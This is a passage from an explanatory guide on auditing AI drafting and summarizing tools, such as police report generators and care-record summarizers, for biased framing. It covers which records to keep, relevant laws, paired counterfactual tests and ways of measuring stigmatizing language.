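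At least one suspected passage may have been too harsh rather than too kind. It described a family home with stained carpets, a musty odor and mildew "creeping up the walls," and concluded that cleaning had "taken a backseat in this chaotic household." If the worker's notes said only that the house was untidy, the passage could lead to parents losing their child. An audit that looked only for understated risk would miss that error.

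OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until November 5, 2026. Blocking public chatbots also helps auditors, because an organization can keep records only from tools it controls.

### What to keep

A full audit needs seven things from each case, and losing any of them closes off part of the inquiry.

| What to keep | What the auditor cannot tell without it |
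|---|---|
| Source: the recording, transcript or earlier notes | Whether the draft added, dropped or softened anything |
| Prompt, with the template, the settings and anything the user typed in | Whether a slant came from the model or from its instructions |
| Model version | Whether an update explains a change, and whether a test today applies to last year's records |
| Draft | Which words came from the tool and which from the professional |
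| Edits, with times and names | Who changed the draft, in what order and how quickly |
| Signed record | What later decision-makers had in front of them |
| Log of who read the record and what they decided | Whether the wording could have influenced a decision |

The edit history is the easiest of these to do without, because an auditor with both the draft and the signed record can compare them to see the overall change. The source is much harder to replace. Without it, an auditor can look for contradictions within a document, as the Victorian lawyer did, but can't find most omissions that way.

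Privacy is a good reason to delete recordings quickly. People talk about illness, money and abuse in these conversations, and a stored recording can leak. But deletion destroys the best evidence a person has that a summary misrepresented them. A sensible compromise is to keep all seven items for a random sample of cases, for a fixed period, with access limited to the audit, and to tell people about it beforehand. The software should pick the sample, because staff would probably leave out the cases where they approved a draft without reading it.

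### Draft One and the drafts it didn't keep

Axon's Draft One turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the software kept no drafts. The original text disappeared when officers copied it into their report and closed the window.

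An Axon product manager had told a panel that Draft One doesn't save its drafts "by design," because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike one written in a word processor, has two authors. EFF is right, because a word processor has no effect on which parts of an argument the report mentions.

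Many police departments couldn't identify the reports that the software had helped to write. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could, because it put a disclosure at the bottom of each one. It searched for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, who had no such searchable wording, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. Axon, the software's maker, had better information than the departments. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-assisted reports, the company said that it tracked them internally and exported the data.

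An auditor with Palm Beach's 3,000 signed reports could have checked whether the wording differed by race, but not whether the software or the officers caused any difference. Rerunning the same audio through the software would not have recovered the lost drafts, because a model's output can vary from run to run and the supplier may have changed the model.

California has since required police to keep the drafts under SB 524, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, defines the first draft as the narrative that AI produces on its own, and an agency must keep it for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the AI worked from. Each official report must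 name the AI program and state that AI wrote some or all of the report, and the officer must sign to confirm the facts. Utah's law, SB 180, requires only a disclaimer and an accuracy check, as EFF explains. An auditor in Utah can therefore find the reports but may have no drafts to compare them with.

The California law does not require agencies to save the prompt, the model version, the edits or a list of readers. It requires the audit trail to identify the footage, but doesn't itself require the agency to keep that footage as long as the report, so the footage could be deleted first. It also doesn't require anyone to examine the drafts. Outside researchers may have trouble getting them because, according to EFF's guide to requesting these records, California exempts police narratives from public disclosure. A police department can audit its own drafts, and a defense lawyer may obtain the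 one in a client's case, but the lawyer can learn almost nothing about differences between groups from a single draft.

When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that departments using Draft One would need Axon to change the product or would have to save the drafts themselves. Axon changed it. Axon (2025) announced draft retention for US state and local police in its November and December release notes, citing new legislation. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes how it works:

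- **Retention is off by default.** An administrator has to switch it on, and the feature is not available outside the United States.
- **Only the AI's original is saved.** The software doesn't store edited versions. Many departments paste the text into another company's records system, so an auditor has to match each draft to a signed report stored elsewhere.
- **The officer's own input is lost.** Before generating a draft, an officer can type or dictate extra details, which the software works into the narrative. The log records that the officer did this but not what they said.
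- **Drafts can disappear with the footage.** An optional setting deletes a draft once the agency has deleted all the evidence behind it. Axon advises agencies that keep reports longer than evidence to leave this off, and a California agency that ignored the advice could break the law.
- **Finding the reports is easier.** Administrators can now list all users' Draft One activity and download the saved drafts in bulk.

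These changes make a real audit possible in departments that turn retention on, but the missing input is a serious gap. If a draft calls a driver "agitated" and nothing in the audio supports it, the model may have invented the word, or the officer may have dictated it. An auditor would do best to start with drafts whose logs show no added details.

If a department uses Axon's own records system, even those drafts draw on both the audio and whatever the officer has already entered in the report's other fields. Those fields can include a suspect's race, so the model may receive it even if nobody mentions it aloud. Officers also choose each draft's length, from about 200 to 800 words. If they choose short drafts more often in one neighborhood, reports about its residents will leave out more, even if the model is unbiased. Comparing drafts of similar length would remove most of that effect.

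Jay Stanley (2026) of the American Civil Liberties Union suggests another reason for wanting the originals. He argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that companies selling several police products have an incentive to keep unflattering details about those products out of reports. Axon, for example, also makes Tasers. An auditor with the audio and the drafts could check whether the drafts mention a Taser every time the officers do.

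### Legal duties that can support an audit

Few laws explicitly require an audit of framing. Some laws give organizations a reason to do one, and others give the people described in the records a way to obtain evidence.

In Great Britain, the strongest legal basis is the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. It requires public bodies, including councils, NHS trusts and police forces, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. It did so even though there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. The supplier regarded its training data as a trade secret, but the court held that this did not relieve the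 force of its duty.

A council that buys a summarizing tool on the supplier's assurance is in a similar position. But the duty concerns how a public body makes its decisions, so it doesn't guarantee a fair tool or prescribe a particular test. It covers characteristics such as age, disability, race and sex, but not poverty, and equality law excludes addiction from its definition of disability. A council could therefore satisfy the duty without checking how the tool treats some of the groups most at risk.

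Data-protection law in the UK and the EU requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and lets people see the data held about them, correct errors and add what is missing. The right of access can extend to a stored recording or draft as well as the signed record, though an organization can't hand over what it has deleted. The right to complete a record helps with omissions such as Mrs. Hale's falls, but much less with a word like "independently," because an organization can answer that this is a professional's opinion and was recorded correctly. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, which helps a person argue that a true but incomplete summary is inaccurate for deciding on care. OVIC reasoned similarly about the doll, though under Victorian law.

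These rights belong to individuals, so an auditor can see a pattern only if someone collects the corrections. The auditor may learn more from the impact assessment that an organization must write before it processes data in ways likely to put people at high risk. If the organization claims in the assessment that the tool is unbiased, the auditor can ask what evidence supports the claim.

In US health care, a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires organizations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify "patient care decision support tools" that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This requirement took effect on May 1, 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity, but the requirement for the other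 characteristics still stood at the end of 2025.

Whether the rule covers ambient scribes is debatable. A supplier can argue that a scribe only documents a visit and doesn't support a clinical decision. That argument is weaker for software that summarizes a chart to help a specialist decide how urgently to see someone. Even if the rule covers that software, its wording fits language models poorly, because they pick up facts such as race or sex from the text instead of taking them as labeled inputs, as a risk calculator does.

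Many of these tools seem to fall within the high-risk categories of the EU's AI Act, but their suppliers may be able to claim an exemption. The Act classes as high-risk certain systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for benefits and services or to examine asylum claims. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and build in logging. It exempts a system that performs only a preparatory task for an assessment and doesn't profile the person, and a supplier can say that summarizing an interview is such a task. The supplier makes this judgment itself and must document it, and regulators can ask for the document.

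The exemption depends on the tool not materially influencing the decision. If caseworkers in a reader test decided differently after reading differently framed summaries, that would be direct evidence that it does. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. An auditor should confirm the current date before relying on the duties.

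Legal support can also shrink. Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new version focuses on disclosure and drops the bias audit requirements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the governor signed it in May.

A purchase contract is often more useful to an auditor than any of these laws. Before signing, a hospital or council can insist on a test account that runs the same model as the live tool, notice of every model change, bulk export of prompts and drafts, and permission to publish the audit's results. A small council has little bargaining power with a supplier that serves dozens of others, but councils that use the same tool could negotiate together and share the cost of one audit.

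## Testing the tool with paired records

To find out whether a tool treats women and men differently, an auditor can give it the same record twice, once about a woman and once about a man, and compare the drafts. The two versions are a counterfactual pair because they differ only in the characteristic under test. There is no real Mr. Hale with the same arthritis and the same two falls as Mrs. Hale, but an auditor testing a language model can create him. If the drafts then differ consistently, the change of gender caused the difference. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that a matched pair still can't show why the model responded to that change.

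### Building and running the pairs

The best records for testing are real ones from the service that uses the tool. Where privacy rules prevent this, synthetic records can be used instead. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of 70 invented hospital patients with roughly 20 to 50 notes each, which a team at NHS England made with OpenAI's GPT-4o. But synthetic records reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote them. GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy until the team began choosing allergies at random, weighted by how common each one is.

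The auditor then removes records in which the characteristic affects the facts. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage (sorting patients by urgency), leaves out pregnancy and testicular, ovarian, prostate and cervical complaints, because changing the patient's gender would make those cases implausible.

Swapping the subject's gender can require decisions about other people in the record. Mrs. Hale becomes Mr. Hale, "she" becomes "he," and the daughter stays a daughter. A husband would be harder to handle. Keeping him would also change the subject's sexual orientation, while turning him into a wife would change a second person, and a model may treat a wife who cooks as less remarkable than a husband who does. Either choice is defensible if the auditor applies it to every record and reports it.

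*EQUITRIAGE* uses several kinds of swap, which can help an auditor narrow down the cause of a difference:

| Version of the record | Example | What it helps the auditor find out |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and first name changed | Keisha becomes a man with a man's name | Whether the two cues together affect the draft |
| Gender changed, name kept | "Keisha, 59-year-old male" | Whether the stated gender matters without help from the name |
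| Name changed, gender and race kept | Keisha becomes Aaliyah | How much drafts differ when nothing relevant has changed |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | A 59-year-old patient | Whether the tool plays down women's needs or plays up men's |

Before using a pair, the auditor checks that the two versions differ only in names, titles, pronouns and words such as "lady". A program can list every word that differs, and a person can read the list. Any other difference is a mistake.

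The tool then summarizes both versions with the same template and settings, each in a new session so that it can't draw on the other. It has to do this several times, because a model's output varies even when its input doesn't. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Instability Floors* that a clinical AI system changed its action in 8.7 percent of pairs of identical runs. One pair in which Mr. Hale's falls appear and Mrs. Hale's don't therefore doesn't prove bias. Evidence of bias would be falls missing more often from the women's drafts than from the men's across many records.

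### What counterfactual fairness requires

The fullest paired test of care records so far is Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. It rests on a definition by Kusner and colleagues, under which a model is counterfactually fair to a person if

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

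for every possible output *y* and every other value *a′* of the characteristic.

*A* is the characteristic, such as gender, and *a* is the person's actual gender. *X* is everything else about the person, *Ŷ* is the model's output, and the arrow means "with the characteristic set to." For Mrs. Hale, the left side is the probability that the model writes a particular summary when her record lists her as a woman. The right side is the probability that it writes the same summary, pronouns aside, when her record lists her as a man. The two probabilities must be equal for every summary the model could write, but individual drafts don't have to match. A model that mentions the falls in 80 percent of its drafts passes on that point if it does so for both Mr. and Mrs. Hale.

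Kusner's definition works well for outputs that are easy to compare, such as insurance premiums. A model could write too many different summaries for an audit to check the equation for all of them, so auditors compare features of the text instead, such as whether a draft mentions a fall or how often it uses the word "unable." If one feature is reliably more common for men, the equation fails, but matching results on every chosen feature don't prove that it holds, because the drafts may still differ in a feature that nobody measured.

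### Rickman's audit of London care records

Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people who received care through one London council. As part of each assessment, a social worker had written a "pen portrait" of the person's needs. Rickman kept the 2,030 portraits of at least 200 words, then removed near-duplicates, portraits of more than 500 words, and those that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts.

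Meta's Llama 3 model prepared the pairs. It copied out each portrait with corrected spelling and punctuation, then rewrote that copy for the other gender. A program counted the sentences in each version and the words in each sentence, ignoring gendered words such as "man" and "woman," and Rickman dropped every pair whose counts differed. That left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men. The average age was 82.5.

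Four models summarized the portraits. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were both released in 2024, and two models from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5, served as benchmarks. Each model summarized both gender versions of every portrait at six maximum lengths, from 50 tokens (words or parts of words) to no limit. Multiplying 617 portraits by two genders, four models and six lengths gives 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release reports 29,616 pairs, double the correct number.

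Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, while Gemma showed many. The table gives counts from Gemma's 3,702 summaries about women and 3,702 about men.

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 | 5 percent more |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 | 8 percent more |
| "require" | 1,498 | 1,845 | 23 percent more |
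| "unable" | 276 | 373 | 35 percent more |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 | 59 percent more |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 | 17 more uses |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 | 37 percent fewer |

Most of these differences favor men where care depends on need. A few fit this pattern less well, since Gemma also used "able" and "happy" more often for men.

The average differences are modest. The men's summaries had about one extra physical health term for every five or six summaries, and the 18 uses of "disabled" may describe only a few people, because the models summarized each portrait six times. But some individual pairs differed greatly. From the same portrait, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility," while the woman's summary read "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man went into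 hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19," while the woman had "subsequent health complications."

Rickman selected these examples to illustrate the pattern, and chance alone would produce some striking contrasts among thousands of pairs. The examples still show what the counts can mean for one person. A manager reading that sentence about the 84-year-old woman wouldn't learn from it that she had no care package.

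The hundreds of extra health terms in Gemma's summaries of men must come mainly from omissions in the women's summaries, not from invented illnesses in the men's. Rickman searched all the summaries and their sources for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a summary contained a diagnosis missing from its source, 11 about women and 7 about men. That is too few to explain the difference. However, the check covered only diagnoses, and "complex" isn't one. If the source never called the person's history complex, then Gemma added a judgment to the man's summary and left nothing out of the woman's. The auditor has to read the source to tell whether Gemma added the word to one summary or omitted it from the other.

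Part of Gemma's bias may come from how it opens summaries. It was more likely to open a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him ("Mr Smith has care needs"). The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in summaries for women and 2,726 times in those for men. In a short summary, describing the document leaves less room for details such as a diagnosis. An auditor could test this explanation by instructing the model to begin with the person and running the pairs again. If the gap shrank, the council would have an easy partial remedy.

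The older models differed more in which facts they chose for men and women. In one pair, BART added that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but didn't write this about the man. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men. These numbers are too small for statistical significance, but Rickman is right that a single such sentence could affect what a care worker does. T5 wrote that one man was reluctant to have cream applied to a rash. When the same record was changed to describe a woman, T5 wrote that she "occasionally refuses care" and is abusive.

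### Weak points in the design

Llama 3 prepared the paired texts and was also the only model whose summaries showed no gender bias, which raises doubts about that result. If it had introduced gendered wording into the pairs, all four models would have received that wording, and Llama 3's own summaries would probably have reflected it. Rickman also reports that terms for health and the other themes appeared equally often in the male and female versions. A more serious concern is that Llama 3 may summarize text it has tidied itself more evenly than a social worker's hurried writing, so its result might not hold for raw notes.

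The procedure also had a small imbalance, because each swapped version went through Llama 3 twice and each version in the original gender only once. More of the portraits were originally about women, so more of the male versions went through twice. Anyone repeating the study could analyze the 361 portraits of women separately from the 256 of men, since a real effect of gender should appear in both groups. Making the swaps with a model that isn't being tested would be even simpler.

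Counting words is a loose check on whether the versions match, since replacing "refuses" with "declines" would pass. The program also skipped common words such as "the," and the standard list of such words in spaCy, the software Rickman used, includes "not." The check could therefore miss a statement reversed by adding or removing "not." A list of every changed word would show the reversal.

The exclusions matter more, because a softened summary could be especially dangerous when the record mentions domestic violence. Rickman had a sound reason to remove these records, since a man's account of abuse may not describe the same situation as a woman's. An auditor can test them without swapping anything, by comparing each summary with its source and recording whether the summary still mentions the violence and how serious it makes it sound.

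Rickman limited the texts to 500 words partly because an ordinary graphics card has limited memory, and real care records couldn't be moved to more powerful computers in the cloud. Rickman sees no compelling reason to expect gendered language to differ in longer texts. That may be true of the wording, but a model that condenses 20 years of notes has to leave out far more than one that condenses a single page, so omission bias has more room to develop. The portraits were also a professional's finished prose, which is more like the old notes a chart summarizer works from than the rambling conversation an ambient scribe records.

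All four models are now old, and in 2025 LSE said it was unclear which models councils were using. But the result held in one repetition on different data. Rickman generated about 400 synthetic care notes so that others could run the analysis. With these notes, men's health again came up more often in Gemma's output, while Llama 3's output again showed no significant difference. The code and synthetic notes are public as *samrickman/evaluate-llm-gender-bias-ltc* (2024), so a council with a technical team could run the same test on its own tool.

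### Newer models

Recent paired tests have mostly asked models for recommendations rather than summaries, so they can't settle whether newer models write as Gemma did, but they do suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* describes a test in which researchers showed 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without a label for the patient's race or sex. The labels changed some of the advice from all three models. The changes were small, less than 6 percent of the distance between adjacent categories on any graded outcome, and they affected different outcomes in different models.

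*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports larger figures from tests of emergency triage. Swapping the patient's gender changed the decision in 9.9 to 43.8 percent of cases, depending on which of five commercial models made it. Some of those changes must be random variation of the kind Bellibatlu and colleagues measured, and the tests covered triage decisions rather than written notes. For a buyer, the useful finding is the variation between models. Llama 3 and Gemma, which were released in the same year, also gave opposite results on care records, so a council can't infer much about its own tool from tests of someone else's.

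### Axon's test of a single word

Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) describes two tests of racial bias in Draft One, both using 382 sample police reports. In the paired test, Axon changed only the word for the suspect's race in each transcript. For example, a theft victim might describe the person who stole her purse as an Asian, Black, Hispanic or white man, and a fifth version was racially neutral. Axon checked whether each draft was consistent with the transcript and contained all the relevant facts, and counted the incriminating words it used about the suspect, such as "fled" instead of "left." Axon found no statistically significant difference between races.

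Much of this design is worth copying. Changing a single word leaves little room for accidental differences, the neutral version gives a baseline, and counting words like "fled" picks up language in a police report that could harm a suspect. The completeness measure is also useful because it can catch omissions. The pain management audit mentions an experiment that gave ChatGPT 100 encounters with HIV patients, varying only their race, and compared the resulting texts by sentiment, subjectivity and reading ease, none of which would reveal that a draft had dropped a symptom.

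Axon's conclusion is harder to rely on than its method. The company was testing its own product, and the announcement gives no scores for any race and no estimate of how large a difference the test could have missed. Axon says more detailed reports will follow. Rickman had 3,702 pairs of summaries for each model, nearly ten times as many per comparison as Axon, and a smaller test could easily miss a gap as small as Gemma's 5 percent. Axon also put race only in the transcript, so the test didn't cover cases where Draft One takes race from the report's other fields.

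In its other test, Axon used transcripts in which nobody mentioned race. It grouped the reports by the race entered on the report form, to see whether less direct cues, such as the incident's location or the words people used, affected the drafts. Again it found no significant difference. This wasn't a paired test, because the incidents in each group were different. If the incidents involving Black suspects happened to be less violent, for example, a tool that described those suspects too harshly could still produce equal counts. If Axon had found a difference, it could have come from the incidents rather than the tool.

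### Names, voices and addresses

A model can infer a person's race or class from cues in a record that states neither. Changing only a label leaves those cues in place, and they may contradict the new label. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore draws its patients' names from pools associated with race and gender, using surname frequencies from the US Census. Names also suggest age and class. An 81-year-old called Keisha would be unusual, and that mismatch, rather than race, might change the model's output. The auditor should therefore match names to the person's generation and use several names for each group.

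Dialect is harder to swap because it runs through everything a person says. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites research that found hidden bias in language models against speakers of African American English. To test a scribe for this, an auditor could write a transcript in two dialects and ask people who speak both to confirm that the meaning is the same. The auditor should drop the passages where they disagree.

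Accents affect the recording before the language model receives any text. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites a study by Koenecke and colleagues in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers. Axon's paired test couldn't detect this disparity because it began with transcripts. An audit of the whole tool needs audio of several people from each group reading the same script, since one voice can't represent everyone with that accent. Comparing the transcripts as well as the drafts then shows where the errors began. Interpreters add another stage. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, which used simulated medical visits in English and Spanish, the scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes.

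A postcode can signal poverty, but swapping Mrs. Hale's address for one in a richer district might also change how far she lives from a shop or a hospital, which is a legitimate fact in a care assessment. The two addresses should therefore be at similar distances from these services.

Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026, *Whose Story Gets Told?*) separated a label's effect from the effect of how people talk. They had three small open models summarize 154 Americans' accounts of their lives. The accounts averaged about 3,500 words, much longer than Rickman's portraits. Each model summarized every account five times with no label and five times with a sentence stating, for example, that the speaker was a Black woman. Since each account stayed the same, a consistent change in the summaries came from that sentence. With a label identifying the speaker as a Black man, all three models were less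 likely to list growth or self-awareness among his core values. With the label, Llama 3.1 listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women.

The unlabeled summaries also differed by group. Qwen 2.5's summaries matched the speaker's meaning least closely for Black men. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the groups told different stories, and some stories may be harder to summarize. But in one alarming case, a Black speaker described growing up with few good experiences of white people, and a summary turned this into "hatred for white people." In a probation file, that phrase could make someone sound dangerous. Subbiah and colleagues say that many of the measured differences were small and that some of the models may still be good enough to use.

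Some patient characteristics belong in the record. The pain management audit cites a triage study in which psychiatric history, homelessness, frequent visits and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance didn't. When only one patient in a pair has a history of addiction, the drafts can differ on that point, since the doctor may need to know about it, but an auditor can check whether everything else stays the same. If a patient with a broken wrist "has severe pain" in one draft and "reports severe pain" in the other, the history of addiction has changed how the pain is described.

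### When the test finds nothing

A test that finds no bias means little unless it could have caught a biased tool. Steen and Markert's *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), which used paired news articles, checked its measures on summarizers that were clearly biased. A council can do something similar by telling its tool to leave out women's falls and then running the paired records through it. If the audit's measures then show no difference, they are failing to detect the bias.

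The same paper shows how much a result depends on what the auditor measures. None of its models had a significant gender bias in choosing which people from the articles to include, but when the models invented people, they favored men. Its article pairs have since become a standard test, and *HALF* (2025) uses 683 of them to compare newer models on one-sentence summaries. A supplier might quote a good score on such a test, but the score would be almost no help in judging whether a page-long care summary plays down arthritis.

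A tool that treats women and men alike may still treat racial groups differently. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tested summaries of résumés and found almost no differences when researchers changed the applicant's gender. When they changed race, all the models but one produced some differences, and Mixtral 8x7B's summaries differed significantly in about 17 percent of the statistical tests. Llama 3's clean result is also limited, since it covered only gender in short care records. Rickman mentions other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia content than in other models' summaries.

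Paired tests also can't detect a fault that affects everyone, such as omitting falls from every summary, or bias already in the source, such as a social worker questioning men more closely than women.

A clean result applies only to the version the auditor tested. Once the pairs exist, running them again takes little work, so a council can repeat the test after each update and compare the results with the previous ones. It should withhold some of the pairs from the supplier, which could otherwise adjust the tool to pass the test on those pairs without making it fairer on other records.

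## Measuring differences in framing

A paired test can produce thousands of drafts, too many to read closely, so auditors measure framing numerically. They can count words from a list, train a classifier, ask a language model to judge, score the sentiment, check each draft against a checklist of source facts, or have people rate it. Some of these measures can show a gender gap where none exists, and most miss understatement. For decisions about care, the checklist is probably best, but it has to be written by someone who knows the eligibility rules.

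### Word lists

A program can count how often each text uses terms from a lexicon, a fixed list of words and phrases treated as signs of stigmatizing language. This takes little computation, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same total. But many listed words are harmless in most sentences.

In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched ambient scribe drafts from the University of California, Irvine, for 251 terms and found 19,877 hits. "Control" (6,935 hits) and "believes" (3,440) made up 52 percent of the total. But "control" is neutral in "blood pressure control," and "believes" may simply report what a patient thinks. Similarly, "failure" (1,507) can come from "heart failure," and "non-alcoholic" (38) from the name of a liver disease.

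Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, had three clinicians read matches to a list of 55 terms in context. The list covered praise as well as stigma. In childbirth notes from a New York health system, the clinicians judged 54 percent of the matches neutral and 18.7 percent stigmatizing. In notes from a Boston hospital, 60 percent were neutral. The word "happy" appeared in all three categories. A patient was "happy to go home today" (praise), a doctor was "happy to cover" pain relief (neutral), and another patient was "just not happy" with her room (stigmatizing).

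An auditor can correct a count by reading a sample of the hits. When a few words dominate, it is best to sample them separately. Here is how that would work for the Irvine total, with invented results for the reading:

| Term | Hits | Hits read | Judgmental when read | Estimated judgmental hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "control" | 6,935 | 100 | 2 | 140 |
| "believes" | 3,440 | 100 | 10 | 340 |
| All other terms | 9,502 | 200 | 60 | 2,850 |
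| Total | 19,877 | 400 | 72 | 3,330 |

On these numbers, about 17 percent of the hits are real. Allowing for sampling error, the number of real hits is between roughly 2,700 and 4,000. Most of that uncertainty comes from the third row, so the auditor should read more hits from that row.

The list also misses judgmental wording that isn't on it. To estimate how much, the auditor reads a random sample of texts with no hits and combines the two results:

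$$\text{corrected rate} = f p + (1 - f)m$$

Here *f* is the share of texts with at least one hit, *p* is the share of those texts that really contain judgmental wording, and *m* is the share of texts without a hit that contain it. About 21 percent of the Irvine draft sections had a hit. If *p* were 20 percent and *m* were 2 percent, the corrected rate would be 5.9 percent, and more than a quarter of the texts with judgmental wording would have no hit.

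The auditor has to make this correction separately for each group. Records of people with diabetes or high blood pressure will contain more matches for "control," so a group with more of these illnesses will seem to face more stigma. A paired test removes most of this problem, because both versions describe the same illnesses. But a tool that mentions men's blood pressure more often than women's would still appear to stigmatize men, when the actual fault is that it leaves out information about women.

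Lists from medical research also lack the words that play down a need. To make new lists for the London care records, Rickman read a sample of the records, chose four themes (physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language), had Llama 3 and Gemma extract matching terms from the sources, and removed the irrelevant terms by hand.

Even word lists made for the purpose can hide a difference if the auditor compares only totals. Gemma was the model whose summaries played down women's needs, yet they contained 22,143 subjective terms for women and 22,153 for men. BART's totals for mental health terms didn't differ significantly between women and men, but it used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men, and "anxious" once for women and 30 times for men. Rickman therefore also compared the frequency of every word in the output. That comparison turned up "despite"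 and "text", which nobody would have put on a list of stigmatizing words.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to sort texts from examples that people have already labeled, so it can take account of the words around "difficult" or "happy." Researchers usually report its performance as an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*P* is precision, the share of flagged texts that are stigmatizing, and *R* is recall, the share of stigmatizing texts that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1.

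The best classifier that Landi and colleagues trained on childbirth notes scored 0.96 on other childbirth notes, but only 0.66 on the Boston notes, which came from several specialties. In the childbirth notes, "difficult" could describe the delivery of a baby, while in the Boston notes it described a patient with a history of alcohol abuse as "a difficult historian." A classifier trained on the more varied Boston notes had a smaller drop, from 0.80 on Boston notes to 0.71 on childbirth notes. Landi and colleagues conclude that specialty matters more than hospital. That may be right, but their test changed specialty and hospital at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

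Some classifiers transfer well. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a study of addiction care, reports 97.2 percent accuracy on intensive care notes and 97.9 percent at a second health system. The model also found stigmatizing notes that the human annotators had missed, so a disagreement with annotators is not always the classifier's mistake.

But accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when stigmatizing language is rare. In Himmelstein's admission notes, where 2.5 percent contained a listed word, a program that never flagged anything would be 97.5 percent accurate. None of these scores measures how a classifier would perform on social care records, which have a different vocabulary. A council that wanted to use one would first need people to label a few hundred of its own records, even just to test it.

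### Language models as judges

A language model can do the same job from written instructions, with few labeled examples or none. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, compared the two approaches on sentences from Boston discharge summaries. "In-context learning" means putting the instructions and any examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model. The last three rows give their best results:

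| Method | Labeled sentences used as examples or for training | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence | 0 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2, instructions only | 0 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3, instructions and examples | 32 | 0.90 |
| RoBERTa, trained classifier | 3,543 | 0.93 |

The first row follows from the makeup of the dataset, in which 64 percent of the sentences were stigmatizing, and isn't a result from the study. It makes 0.86 look less impressive. The dataset also contains only sentences selected for having a suspect word such as "noncompliant." The scores therefore don't measure how well a model would find stigmatizing language in ordinary text, or detect wording that isn't on any list.

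More detailed instructions made the models much more accurate. When Chen and colleagues asked only whether a sentence conveyed stigmatization, the models averaged 69.4 percent accuracy. The average rose to 80.7 percent when the prompt pointed to the suspect word and described Park's five categories.

RoBERTa had the best overall score, but its recall for one age group differed from the median group's by 10.8 percentage points, while the gaps for the prompted models stayed below 1.6 points. For comparing groups, similar recall across groups matters more than the overall score. If a classifier misses more insults in older people's records, the audit will overstate how well the tool treats older people.

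Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested 12 combinations of model size, prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) on 3,643 hospital notes, about half of them stigmatizing. The most accurate combination classified 70.2 percent of the notes correctly. It correctly identified 94.1 percent of the stigmatizing notes but only 47.4 percent of the neutral ones. Without the six examples in its prompt, the same model at the same temperature correctly identified only 15.2 percent of the stigmatizing notes and 98.3 percent of the neutral ones. Changing the temperature had much less effect.

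With this many false alarms, most flags in an audit of ordinary records would be wrong. If 50 notes in 1,000 were stigmatizing, the most accurate combination would correctly flag 47 and wrongly flag about 500 of the other 950, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

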